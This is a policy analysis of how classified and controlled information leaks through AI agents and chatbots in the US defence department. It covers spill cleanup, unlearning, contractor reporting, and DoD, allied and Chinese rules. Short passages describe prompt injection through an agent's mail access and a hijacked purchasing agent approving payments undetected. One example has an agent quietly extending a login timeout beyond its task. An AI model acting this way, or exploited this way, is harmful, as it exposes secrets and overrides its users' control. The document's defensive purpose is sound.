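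Suppose an officer retypes a paragraph from a plan on SIPRNet into an ordinary NIPRNet document and leaves off the marking. The paragraph gives the squadron's departure date, which is Secret. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the logistics captain pastes it into her AI agent and asks for a packing timetable. The agent writes one and, at her request, emails it to two officers and a freight company. At 2 p.m., one of those officers recognises the date as Secret.

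Deleting the chat could destroy evidence while leaving most of the copies in place, and emailing the security office to ask whether the paragraph is really Secret would create another copy. NIST advises reporting a spill through a channel that wasn't involved in it, so the captain should go to the security office in person or phone it, without mentioning the date. She also shouldn't ask the agent to find and delete the copies, because it would have to read the date again and its searches would add to the log.

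Security staff suspend the agent and cut off the affected accounts. They must deal with the backups before evening, since most backup systems run at night. They also save the session and its logs on a system approved for Secret, because these may be the only evidence of where the text went. Everyone on the clean-up team needs a clearance for the spilled information.

The official responsible for the date's classification has 72 hours to review it. The date may still be Secret, it may have lost its sensitivity, or so many people may have seen it that further protection is pointless. The team has to isolate the copies without waiting for the answer.

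CNSS lists 15 questions for the inquiry, including what route the information took, where it is now and who had access to it. An agent makes the route harder to trace because it rewrites what it reads. For example, a search for the captain's paragraph would miss a timetable with the line "all crates sealed two days before departure, on the seventh", although a reader could work out the departure date from it.

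The team therefore has to trace the information through the log rather than by searching for its wording. The agent had the paragraph in its context for everything it wrote in that session after ten o'clock, so a cleared person has to read all of that output. If the agent saved the date in its long-term notes, any later session that loaded the note is suspect too. The team should search by session number where it can, since typing the date into an ordinary search tool would record the date in that tool's log.

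| Where the text may be | Who can delete it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The platform's administrator; the captain may only be able to hide it | Look up the session number in the database, not the chat window |
| Agent memory | The captain or the administrator | Read the stored notes, then confirm in the log that a new session loads none of them |
| Search index | The index's administrator | Clean the source document, rebuild the index and look for the old passage's number |
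| Cached files | The platform or cloud operator | Have the operator clear the cache and show the record of it |
| Supplier's logs | The supplier | Inspect them if the contract allows it; otherwise rely on a written statement |
| Backups | The backup administrator | Restore a copy on an isolated machine and search it |
| Sent messages | Each recipient's mail administrator | Match the deletions against the mail server's list of recipients |

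Asking the agent whether it remembers the date is a poor check. It may fail to retrieve a note that still exists, or guess the date from other files.

### Copies outside the DoD's control

CNSS lists seven ways to clean up a spill, from ordinary deletion to giving up the storage device. If the device is in an area the agency controls, cleanup can usually wait until the device leaves, provided that staff isolate the spilled data and keep unauthorised people out. A server in a DoD building could therefore hold the captain's paragraph for years under those conditions.

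In a commercial cloud, the sensitive information may be spread over several disks that also hold other customers' data. The operator can't shred those disks for one customer or relabel them Secret. If it encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, it can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key, but the customer then loses everything else encrypted with that key.

The DoD manual accepts overwriting for spills up to Secret. For Top Secret and compartmented material, the only way it recognises to clean a device is to physically destroy it, although the DoD can instead keep using the device at the higher level. This could be a serious problem on the classified clouds where the DoD plans to run AI. If someone pastes material from a bomber programme into an agent not approved for that programme, following the manual strictly may mean destroying equipment that many other people are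 using.

The DoD's position is even weaker if the captain used a personal chatbot account. Where a company has no relevant contract with the government, CNSS applies the clean-up steps only "to the extent practical". The DoD can ask the company to delete the text, but the instruction provides no way to compel it or to inspect its servers. An organisation needs a contract that covers deletion and inspection before the first spill.

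The two officers have clearances, so a reminder that the date is Secret and needs protection is normally enough. The freight clerk who received the email is an outsider, and the Department of the Air Force lets local commanders decide whether to talk to outsiders, based on whether a talk would make the person more able or willing to protect the information. Telling the clerk that the date is Secret would also confirm that it is correct. Asking him to delete an email sent in error might attract less attention, but it would give him no reason to keep quiet about what he read.

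### Changing what leaked

If the captain had also pasted a password, staff would need to replace it within minutes, without waiting to trace the copies, because nobody can prove that a stranger did not copy it. An administrator should disable the old password so that any copies are useless, close any open sessions and issue a new password. Changing the password alone may leave an intruder logged in. The administrator should then check the logs for any use of the old password since the leak, and for new accounts or access keys that an intruder may have created as a way back in.

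The credentials in the Accenture allegations would have needed the same treatment on the day of discovery, whether or not anyone had collected them. The new password should also not be stored in the agent's notes or configuration files. NIST has a control against storing unencrypted passwords in applications.

Sometimes commanders can change a plan in the same way. The DoD manual lists new plans, procedures and system designs among the possible countermeasures, and allows staff to start on them before the classification review is finished. Moving the squadron's departure from the ninth to the sixth would make the leaked date wrong, but staff would have to rebook the fuel and the hotel. Commanders cannot change an informant's name, or quickly rebuild a radar whose range has leaked.

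The DoD aims to finish a damage assessment within six months. The manual requires one for cases involving espionage, intelligence information or leaks to the media, and only encourages one in others. A departure date pasted into an agent might therefore never get a full assessment, although CNSS requires agencies to determine the damage from any possible compromise of classified information.

The manual also rejects punishment alone as a response. Reprimanding the captain would not explain why a Secret date was in an unmarked document, or why her agent could email a freight company without a second check.

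### Text a model has learned

Deletion is hardest if a supplier has already trained a model on the sensitive text. Because of OpenAI's promise about training on GenAI.mil data, this is mainly a danger with personal accounts. Suppliers collect text before they train on it, so a quick deletion request may keep the text out of the next training run.

Once a model has been trained on the paragraph, the only sure way to remove the text's influence is to restore a version from before the text was used and repeat all the later training without it. This could be very expensive for one paragraph, and the supplier has to know exactly when the text was first used in training.

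Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model. A common approach uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of text. Engineers change the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

The number λ determines how strongly training pushes the model away from the unwanted text. If λ is too small, the model may still reproduce that text. If it is too large, the model gets worse at other things, because it uses the same weights to recall unrelated facts.

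Even a good result shows only that the model has become bad at predicting those particular words. It might still reveal the date in answer to a different question, or after further training on related material. The engineers would also need the Secret paragraph to make the model unlearn it, and sharing it with them would be a second spill unless they had clearances and used an approved system.

If a model has been trained on the text, it is safest to assume that the text cannot be fully removed. The DoD could restrict or withdraw a model it controls, but it can't recall a public model whose weights people have already downloaded.

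### The 72-hour rule for contractors

Defence contractors have a separate duty to report. It comes from a clause in the DoD's purchasing rules, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause applies when a contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects any of the following:

- an unclassified system, owned or operated by or for the contractor, that handles covered defense information, which is broadly the CUI involved in its DoD work
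- the covered information on that system
- the contractor's ability to provide support that its contract designates as operationally critical

The definition of a cyber incident covers actions through a computer network that lead to a compromise, even an unintentional one. An engineer who pastes controlled drone designs from a company laptop into a personal chatbot has probably caused a cyber incident, even though no hacker was involved.

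The contractor must report to the DoD within 72 hours of discovering the incident. If an agent leaks data in March and the contractor finds out in May, the 72 hours start in May. The contractor must also look for evidence of what was compromised, including on other parts of its network. Filing the report requires a DoD-approved digital certificate, so a contractor that applies for one only after an incident may lose much of the 72 hours.

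The contractor must then preserve complete copies (images) of the affected systems, along with all relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report, in case the DoD wants them. The clause does not mention prompts or agent memory, but an image of a laptop would include any stored there. Someone has to switch off any automatic deletion first.

Copies on a supplier's servers are harder to preserve. A contractor that puts covered information in an outside cloud service must make sure the provider meets a federal security standard and accepts the same reporting and preservation duties. An employee's personal chatbot account is unlikely to come with such an agreement.

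The clause does not cover classified systems, which have their own reporting rules, or DoD staff working on the department's own systems. It also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

A contractor working on a DoD network is a less obvious case. The system might count if the contractor operates it for the government, but perhaps not if the contractor's staff only log in to it. This distinction may matter in the Accenture dispute, where it is still unclear whether the clause applied. Matt Triner, a consultant who commented on the case, thought an incident like the one described would "absolutely" need reporting (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

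A similar duty may soon apply to contractors across the government. A draft rule from January 2025 would have given them eight hours to report an incident involving controlled unclassified information (CUI). The version proposed in June 2026 allows 72 hours and covers both suspected and confirmed incidents, according to The National Law Review's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026). The rule was close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

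### Why a contractor might stay silent

Reporting depends heavily on the honesty of the company that made the mistake, which may fear losing its contracts. The clause offers some reassurance, since the DoD must guard against the unauthorised release of information that identifies the contractor. But the DoD may pass a report to criminal and counterintelligence investigators.

A simple calculation shows the temptation. Let L be what the company would lose with the contract, q the chance that reporting costs it the contract, p the chance that someone discovers its silence, and F the extra penalty for hiding the incident. If discovery always costs the company the contract, silence is cheaper on average when

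p × (L + F) < q × L

Suppose the contract is worth $10 million in profit, reporting carries a 30% risk of losing it, and the penalty for concealment is $5 million. Reporting then costs $3 million on average, and silence costs $15 million if the company is found out. A company that cared only about money would stay silent if it thought the chance of discovery was below 20%.

The penalty can be substantial. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has collected over $80 million in cybersecurity settlements since October 2021 under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly make false claims for payment.

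Contractors must still report incidents, but incidents may now be less likely to be discovered because fewer outsiders will be checking the systems where they happen. In July 2026 the DoD suspended its programme of outside security assessments for contractors while it reviews the programme, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026).

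Employees face a similar choice on a smaller scale. In a sample record in the Air Force's edition of the manual, a civilian who carelessly put Top Secret information in an online résumé is retrained and loses network access for five days. Modest penalties like these make it easier for employees to admit a mistake within the hour, before the information reaches the backups. To make deliberate concealment more likely to be discovered, the DoD could keep its own logs of which agents connect to its systems and store them where the contractor cannot edit them.

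## Which rules govern this use, and do they reach AI agents?

A list of the agents connected to a DoD network is useful only if someone can tell which ones are allowed. The main US rules address phone apps, software development and AI suppliers. An agent that reads a captain's email can fall under several of these rules, or not clearly under any.

### Phones and messaging apps

In February 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) raised concerns about the apps staff used for official business on DoD phones. That October, the department's chief information officer issued new rules for unclassified phones and tablets.

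The Department of Defense memo (2023) distinguishes managed apps from unmanaged ones. Central software controls a managed app and can enforce security settings on it, so the app may handle information up to the level of controlled unclassified information (CUI). An authorising official must approve each managed app and have it re-evaluated at least once a year. All other apps, such as airline apps and fitness trackers, are unmanaged. Staff may have them on a work phone only if the phone keeps them separate from managed apps, and may not put nonpublic information into them.

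The memo applies this ban to any unmanaged app with a chat feature, whatever the app's main purpose, and names iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal as examples. On that wording, the ban also covers a chatbot company's phone app. An organisation that needs such an app for a critical mission can request an exception.

The memo covers government phones and the managed section of private phones that the DoD has approved for work. It does not cover ordinary private phones, web pages or desktop programs. A sergeant who pastes a draft schedule into a chatbot's app on a covered phone breaks the memo's rules, but the memo does not apply if he opens the same chatbot in the phone's browser.

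Other rules close part of this gap. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 8170.01, on electronic messaging, bars putting nonpublic information on outside messaging services, no matter who owns the phone. Investigators found that Hegseth had broken this rule. DoD guidance on text messages also applies the records rules to official messages on private devices.

It is not clear that a chatbot counts as a messaging service, since no person receives the messages. But the memo also restates two older rules that would cover a personal chatbot account. One prohibits using personal accounts and unapproved systems for official business that involves CUI, and the other prohibits putting classified information on any unclassified system. It is unclear whether the memo covers giving a chatbot nonpublic information that is not CUI, such as the sergeant's schedule.

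### The September 2026 instruction

The clearest DoD rule on AI tools is in *Accelerated Mission Software*, the software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) linked it to officials' concern about leaks through commercial AI tools.

The instruction allows staff to put nonpublic information into a generative AI service only if the service resides on a DoD information system and the department has approved it for DoD personnel. The Department of War gives code, configuration scripts, schematics, documentation and infrastructure definitions as examples of nonpublic information. An infrastructure definition is a file that specifies which cloud servers to create and how to connect them, so it can reveal as much as a network map.

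| Subject | What the instruction requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A contractual guarantee that the supplier will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train public or outside models | Training of models inside the DoD |
| Audit | Approved tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use | How often anyone checks, and what the record contains |
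| Human review | A person must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions | Who decides which functions are critical |
| Records | Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software | Prompts, files the model read, and tool calls |

Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI, and must treat it as unverified. Whether a person must review the code depends heavily on how the team classifies its own work. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a login page might also extend the idle logout time from 15 minutes to 12 hours. If the team classifies the page as cosmetic, the change may not need anyone's approval. The instruction also requires a security review of all AI-generated code, but does not require a person to do it.

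The rule on records would help investigators find every program written with a faulty model. It would help much less in explaining a leak, because it covers only one item in the captain's specimen log, the model version.

The scope of the ban on outside AI services is also unclear. Its wording covers all nonpublic information, but it appears in a paragraph about AI in software development. It could therefore be read as applying only to programmers, or also to a captain who asks an agent to summarise her mail. The DoD could settle the question by putting the same sentence in a general rule on AI.

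Early research and prototypes funded from certain budget categories are exempt until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. Whether a project like the Army's prototype battlefield network is exempt could therefore depend on which budget funds it.

The instruction's paragraph on AI does not mention agents. It regulates the information that goes into an AI tool and the code that comes out, but not which credentials the tool may use or which websites it may contact while it works. Elsewhere, the instruction requires DoD software to meet security standards that include least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more access than it needs. That requirement would apply to an agent that a DoD team builds as a software project, but it is less clear that it applies to an agent a captain makes in Agent Designer by describing a task.

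### The DoD's guide to AI security

The instruction also requires any AI tools the DoD uses to develop its own software to have been built to the requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). This makes the guide somewhat more binding, although it describes its contents as guidance and best practice. The effect is limited because the guide lets each organisation choose the measures it considers appropriate and feasible.

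The guide applies to AI systems that the DoD operates and to those that contractors operate for it. Each system needs an authorisation, but adding a model to an authorised system does not usually require a new authorisation. The security team assesses and scans the model, and the authorising official decides whether the risk has changed enough to warrant reconsidering the existing authorisation.

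This approach works well when a new version replaces an old one, but an agent's risk can depend more on its tools than on its model. If an office connects an approved assistant to its mail server, the model stays the same, but any outsider who knows the captain's address can now try a prompt injection. The guide recommends a new authorisation when the risk changes, but that requires someone to tell the official about the connection.

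The guide also calls for security staff, data owners and classification officials to consider what separate pieces of information might reveal together. They could notice the risk from the squadron's fuel order, hotel booking and leave notice if all three were in the system at the time. But an agent may combine files that nobody considered or that did not exist yet.

Monitoring is normally compulsory, but an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document the reasons and obtain an exception. If the exception covered an agent that can send email, investigators would have little evidence to work with after a leak.

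### What Congress ordered

The defence policy act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, includes several provisions on AI security or officials' phones. The Congressional Research Service summarises them in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1511 | Encryption, protection against tracking and continuous monitoring for the phones of senior officials and staff in sensitive roles | 18 March 2026 |
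| 1512 | A security policy for all AI used in the DoD | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | A report to Congress on how well current AI security works | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework and contract rules for AI suppliers | None for the framework; a progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A common method for assessing AI models | June 2027 |

The phone provision came soon after the inspector general's report on Hegseth, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The act requires suppliers to hide or disguise the long-lasting identifying numbers that outsiders can use to track a phone. This would make an official harder to track, but it would not have kept Jeffrey Goldberg out of the Signal group, and it does not protect an official who sends the message from a personal phone.

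U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) comes closer to addressing the problems with agents. The policy it requires must address data leakage and prompt injection, among other threats, and set standards for auditing and monitoring. Neither the 2023 memo nor the September instruction's paragraph on AI mentions prompt injection. The report to Congress must assess unauthorised AI software as well as approved tools, so it should cover personal agents if the DoD can find them.

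The act also requires AI content in the DoD's cybersecurity training. The department had refused the inspector general's request to cover outside messaging apps in its annual course, so the course could teach staff about the risks of chatbots without covering Signal.

The supplier rules in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI that the DoD has acquired. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, which should be protected much like the government's national security systems. But Congress also told the DoD to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes such as the DoD's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The DoD has suspended the outside assessments for that certification.

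Another provision bans DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for some research and national security work. A ban by country is simple to apply to a chatbot but harder to apply to an agent such as OpenClaw, because the agent's owner chooses the model and could switch the same installation from an American model to a Chinese one.

The method for assessing models will come last, by June 2027, when GenAI.mil will have been open for a year and a half. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the method must include security requirements and testing procedures.

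### The 2027 act

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 was still a bill in mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cited it by its bill number. The House had passed its version on 22 July. A week before that vote, Senate Democrats had blocked debate over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

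The House bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the DoD. Today, a captain whose agent emails a schedule to the wrong company has to report a spill, but the lesson may stay in her unit. A central programme could show that 40 other agents had made the same mistake. The bill would also speed up approval of new models for the department's AI platforms, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes.

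The Senate bill would require a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It would also standardise the authorisation process across the military services. Both chambers therefore want the DoD to adopt AI faster, and the House bill contains the proposal most likely to reveal how often agents fail. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. If no act passes before the new Congress meets in January, the bills lapse and the committees have to start again.

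### Guidance written for agents

The only detailed government advice in this group specifically about AI agents is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It is not binding, but it deals directly with permissions.

One of its examples is a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's payments, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only when it installs the agent, and other agents gradually come to rely on its decisions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alarm because the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work. The captain's supply agent could fail in the same way if she gave it access to orders as well as mail.

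The agencies also warn against smaller cases of excess access, such as a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and monitor them continuously. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) adds that developers should make clear which instructions take priority and use overlapping controls, so that no single failure can cause harm. Overlapping controls are probably more dependable against prompt injection than instruction priorities.

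The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security rules instead of creating a separate discipline. The DoD has broadly done this, and it avoids duplicate paperwork. But the agencies acknowledge in their guidance that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. A user agreement, for example, depends on the user remembering it and fearing the consequences of breaking it. Technical standards might help more, but NIST's work on them is still at an early stage.

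DoD policy also encourages data sharing. Under a January 2026 strategy memo, the department's AI office can order the release of "any DOW data to cleared users with a valid purpose". An office that refuses must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A valid purpose may mean much the same as need to know. But the memo puts the burden on the office that wants to withhold the data, and a busy office may find it easier to release it.

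### A personal agent on a private phone

Suppose one of the five officers planning the squadron's move has linked OpenClaw to the Signal account on his private phone. The 2023 memo does not cover the phone unless the DoD has approved it for work, but the messaging instruction applies because it bars putting nonpublic information on Signal. All five officers are therefore breaking a rule even without the agent, and the agent makes the consequences worse.

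The rules leave a gap when the chat itself is allowed. DoD officials have permitted such apps for unclassified exercises to account for personnel. In one of these, 60 people might post where they are and when they expect to be back at work. Each message is harmless on its own, but the officer's agent receives them all and could infer that most of the unit is staying near one airfield. Neither the memo nor the September instruction requires the officer to tell the others about the agent.

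An exception for a critical mission has a similar weakness. The memo's procedure concerns the app, but an agent joins as one member's linked device, so the official who grants the exception may never know about it. The approval could forbid members to link agents, but the DoD would have difficulty enforcing that on private phones, since even its inspector general could not examine Hegseth's.

### An approved agent with too many permissions

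Now suppose the captain builds an agent on GenAI.mil, gives it every file on the squadron's shared drive and lets 30 colleagues use it. The drive holds CUI but nothing classified. The agent runs on an approved DoD system rated for CUI, and the supplier has promised not to train its commercial models on the data. If the September instruction's test for where nonpublic information may go applied to office work, the agent would pass it.

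The problem is the agent's access, and the binding rules on access are general. The DoD's guide tells organisations to apply "appropriate user privileges", but the captain has to judge what is appropriate, and she may grant broad access so that the agent can find things. The Five Eyes guidance says never to grant such broad access, but it is only advice.

The DoD could fix much of this without a new law. The platform could start each new agent with no access, make its owner add folders one at a time, and remove its access to any folder that nobody has used for 30 days. It could also require a second person's approval before an owner shares an agent outside the unit. These limits would fit well in the section 1512 policy, since it has to cover both data leakage and monitoring.

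### A contractor's coding agent

The Accenture allegations concern events earlier in 2026, so the September instruction may not have been in force then. If a contractor connected a personal coding agent to a DoD system today, the instruction's ban would closely match the case, because the agent would handle code, configuration scripts and infrastructure definitions, and a personal account is not an approved service on a DoD system.

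However, the instruction applies to DoD organisations and does not name contractors among those it binds. A DoD office that allowed the connection would break the rule. The contractor would probably break it only if the contract, or the user agreement for the DoD account, imposed the same terms. Officials therefore need to copy the ban into contracts, including those signed before September.

The rules for AI suppliers under section 1513 would not help, because they cover AI that the DoD has acquired, and the DoD did not acquire this agent. The 72-hour reporting rule might apply afterwards, but it would not prevent the connection.

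Detection is also uncertain. The instruction requires DoD organisations to keep an automated inventory of commercial software and use it with monitoring tools to find unauthorised programs. A coding agent on the contractor's own laptop might never appear in that inventory, because the DoD system would receive only commands sent through a valid login. If the login required a person to touch a physical key for each sensitive command, the agent would find it harder to use unnoticed, though a contractor who wanted to help it could touch the key each time.

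### Sweden, France, Germany and NATO

In February 2025, a month before the strike plans went into a Signal group, the Swedish armed forces told their staff to use Signal where possible for calls and texts that contain no classified information. The aim was to make interception harder, since phone companies, and anyone who has broken into their networks, can listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary texts. France, Germany and NATO have instead backed messengers that run on servers under official control.

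| Choice | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: Signal for unclassified calls and texts | The content of everyday conversations, on an app that staff already know | Official control over members, linked devices and records |
| France: Tchap, a state messenger for public servants | Control of the servers and of who may open an account | The convenience of an app that outsiders also use |
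| Germany: BwMessenger, for the armed forces | The same, with approval for the lowest German level of classified information | Easy contact with people outside the system |
| NATO: NI2CE, a messenger from one of its two strategic commands | A shared channel that no single company or member state controls | Simplicity, since many nations' staff need accounts and rules |

Sweden and the United States both keep classified information off Signal. Their policies differ mainly on routine official conversations, where the DoD bars anything it has not cleared for release, while Sweden treats an encrypted app as safer than an ordinary call. Sweden's position is reasonable as protection against interception, but encryption does little against the linked-device attacks that Russian hackers have used.

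The Swedish armed forces also defended Signal's encryption, warning that a government proposal to make messaging services store messages for the police would create weaknesses others could exploit. Signal said it would rather leave Sweden than comply. A military that relies on a foreign app can lose it because of a dispute in which it has no part.

Tchap, BwMessenger and NI2CE all use Matrix, an open standard for encrypted messaging. Each organisation can run its own server, and servers can exchange messages if their operators allow it. This could suit the DoD, whose inspector general asked for a messaging tool that works with foreign partners.

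An official messenger can also check new users against a list of staff, so an outsider like Goldberg would normally have no account to add. But this protection depends on the check working. Soon after Tchap's launch in 2019, a security researcher found a flaw that let him register without a government address, and the French authorities had to fix it. In July 2025, the French government told ministries to use Tchap for official business from that September.

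Running the server also gives an organisation some control over agents. Matrix is open, so anyone can write a program that connects to it, including an agent, but the server's operator can refuse programs it has not approved or require an agent to appear in the chat under its own name. No military can impose these rules on Signal. However, a state that runs its own servers must secure and update them, and an intruder who broke into them could learn who talks to whom even if the messages stayed encrypted.

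### China's limits on OpenClaw

China's restrictions target an AI agent rather than a messaging app. In March 2026, the authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Press reports based on unnamed sources said the restrictions also extended to the families of military personnel, but that detail is less certain than a published rule would be.

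There is a plausible reason to include families. A pilot who follows every rule may still text her husband that she will miss his birthday on the ninth. If his agent reads his messages, it sends the news of her absence to the company that runs its model, and may also save it in notes that an attacker could steal. The DoD's messaging rules bind its staff and contractors, so they apply to what the pilot writes but not to the software her husband uses to read it.

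A ban on one product is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide which permissions would be safe. But it also blocks the agent's legitimate uses, and officials would have to keep extending it to competitors and renamed copies, because anyone can freely adapt OpenClaw's code. In a family home, it also depends on relatives obeying, or on surveillance that the United States would find hard to justify. The DoD could at least brief families about agents and ask service members to leave dates and places out of messages home.

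## Do approved AI tools reduce leaks or create larger ones?

China told government offices not to install OpenClaw, while the DoD has mostly tried to keep its staff away from risky AI by supplying approved tools. The argument for this approach is that people use whatever saves them time, so a captain who can summarise her mail on GenAI.mil has less reason to paste it into a private chatbot. The text also stays on a system the DoD can monitor and clean up. The risk is that a platform for three million people leads far more of them to put documents into AI, and one flaw might expose everything they stored.

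The Air Force opened NIPRGPT, its chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops a secure tool so that they would not put sensitive data into unauthorised ones. About 700,000 people across the DoD used it before it closed on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil.

The officials behind GenAI.mil talk more about speed than about reducing leaks. Emil Michael, the DoD's chief technology officer, said at its launch there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance, as BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports. Hegseth called the platform secure and told staff to use AI every day. Faster work might be worth some extra leaks, but that wouldn't mean approved tools reduce them.

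### How common is unapproved use?

In January 2025, DoD employees connected their work computers to servers in China to try DeepSeek's new chatbot. DISA moved to block the site on 28 January, after at least two days of this use, but some employees could still open it the next day, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it kept user data in China, under Chinese law.

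These employees already had approved alternatives. Anyone with a DoD access card could use NIPRGPT. Thousands of staff were also using DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an authorised commercial platform that did not connect them to Chinese servers, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan. Having approved tools did not stop people from trying a famous new one, although some may only have been curious and typed in nothing official.

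Other staff had been downloading earlier DeepSeek code onto their workstations since autumn 2024. Security teams did not object at first because they had not noticed the link to China. Unlike the website, a downloaded model can run without sending anything back to DeepSeek.

Four senators asked the DoD how many employees had connected to the Chinese servers and whether those servers had taken sensitive information (Budd (2025)). There is still no public count. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture, a civilian agency, recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek after blocking it but did not say whether anyone had used it earlier.

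Surveys suggest that unapproved use of AI in general is much more common. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals admit to using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals across all sectors. Military staff face stricter rules and heavier penalties, so they may behave differently and may also be less willing to admit unapproved use.

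Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* links unapproved AI use to a lack of good tools. The survey covered 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In workplaces that provided few approved tools and little support, 64% of workers enthusiastic about AI used personal logins, and 70% used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the research. The figures cover only enthusiasts, who would need to be compared with equally enthusiastic staff in well-equipped workplaces to show that better tools and support change their behaviour.

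### What happened when organisations supplied tools

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking cloud services. As supporters of approved tools would expect, the share of AI users with personal accounts in the organisations it tracks fell from 78% to 47% over a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%.

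But the average organisation also had three times as many AI users by the end of the year. If it began with 100 users, 78 used personal accounts. A year later it had 300 users, and 141 of them (47%) used personal accounts. The number of people using personal accounts therefore rose by about 80%, even though their share fell. This is a rough estimate, because multiplying averages from many organisations doesn't give an exact count.

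Detected violations of data rules doubled to 223 a month in the average organisation, while the number of prompts rose sixfold, so each prompt was about a third as likely as before to produce a detected violation. Half the organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI, so many leaks probably went undetected.

This evidence doesn't prove that supplying tools caused the growth. AI was becoming more popular anyway. Gallup found that the share of US public-sector employees who use AI at work rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025, and nearly all of that rise came before GenAI.mil opened. Without managed accounts, even more people might have used personal ones.

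Netskope's data also gives some support for blocking. The number of AI apps the company tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. However, a block on an office network doesn't cover private phones. In a survey of 500 US employees described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey*, 45% said they had used banned AI tools at work.

The DoD has published no such data for NIPRGPT, the Army's CamoGPT or GenAI.mil. Most of the available evidence comes from interviews in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), conducted in the platform's first weeks. Some troops had previously used public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that this could cause spillage. An infantry corporal who had used only commercial models was now writing his company's standard procedures on GenAI.mil. The platform replaced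 a riskier tool for him, but it gave others who had never used a language model a new way to mishandle documents.

Use of unapproved AI tools evidently continued after GenAI.mil opened. Six months later, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that unauthorised AI tools could cause data leaks, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

### Earlier pauses and blocks

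Before GenAI.mil, the military services made their own decisions about chatbots, and some of them stopped their staff from using particular tools.

| Date | Who acted | What they stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Space Force | Web-based generative AI on government computers, until approved | "Data aggregation risks" |
| January 2025 | Navy | DeepSeek | Security and ethical concerns |
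| January 2025 | DISA | DeepSeek's website | "Operational reasons", according to the notice on users' screens |
| April 2025 | Army | The Air Force's NIPRGPT | Security, data governance, records and cost |

The Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, ordered its pause in a memo that also predicted generative AI would revolutionise the service's work. Chaillan objected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* that a ban would push people onto personal devices and create "more shadow IT and more cyber risk". He said about 500 Space Force members had used Ask Sage without a reported security incident. Chaillan was defending his own product, but the later surveys give his prediction some support.

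Costa's worry about aggregation still applies when the DoD approves a tool, because the harmless-looking pieces of information then accumulate on a DoD system instead of a commercial supplier's. That system is safer, but it will probably hold more of them.

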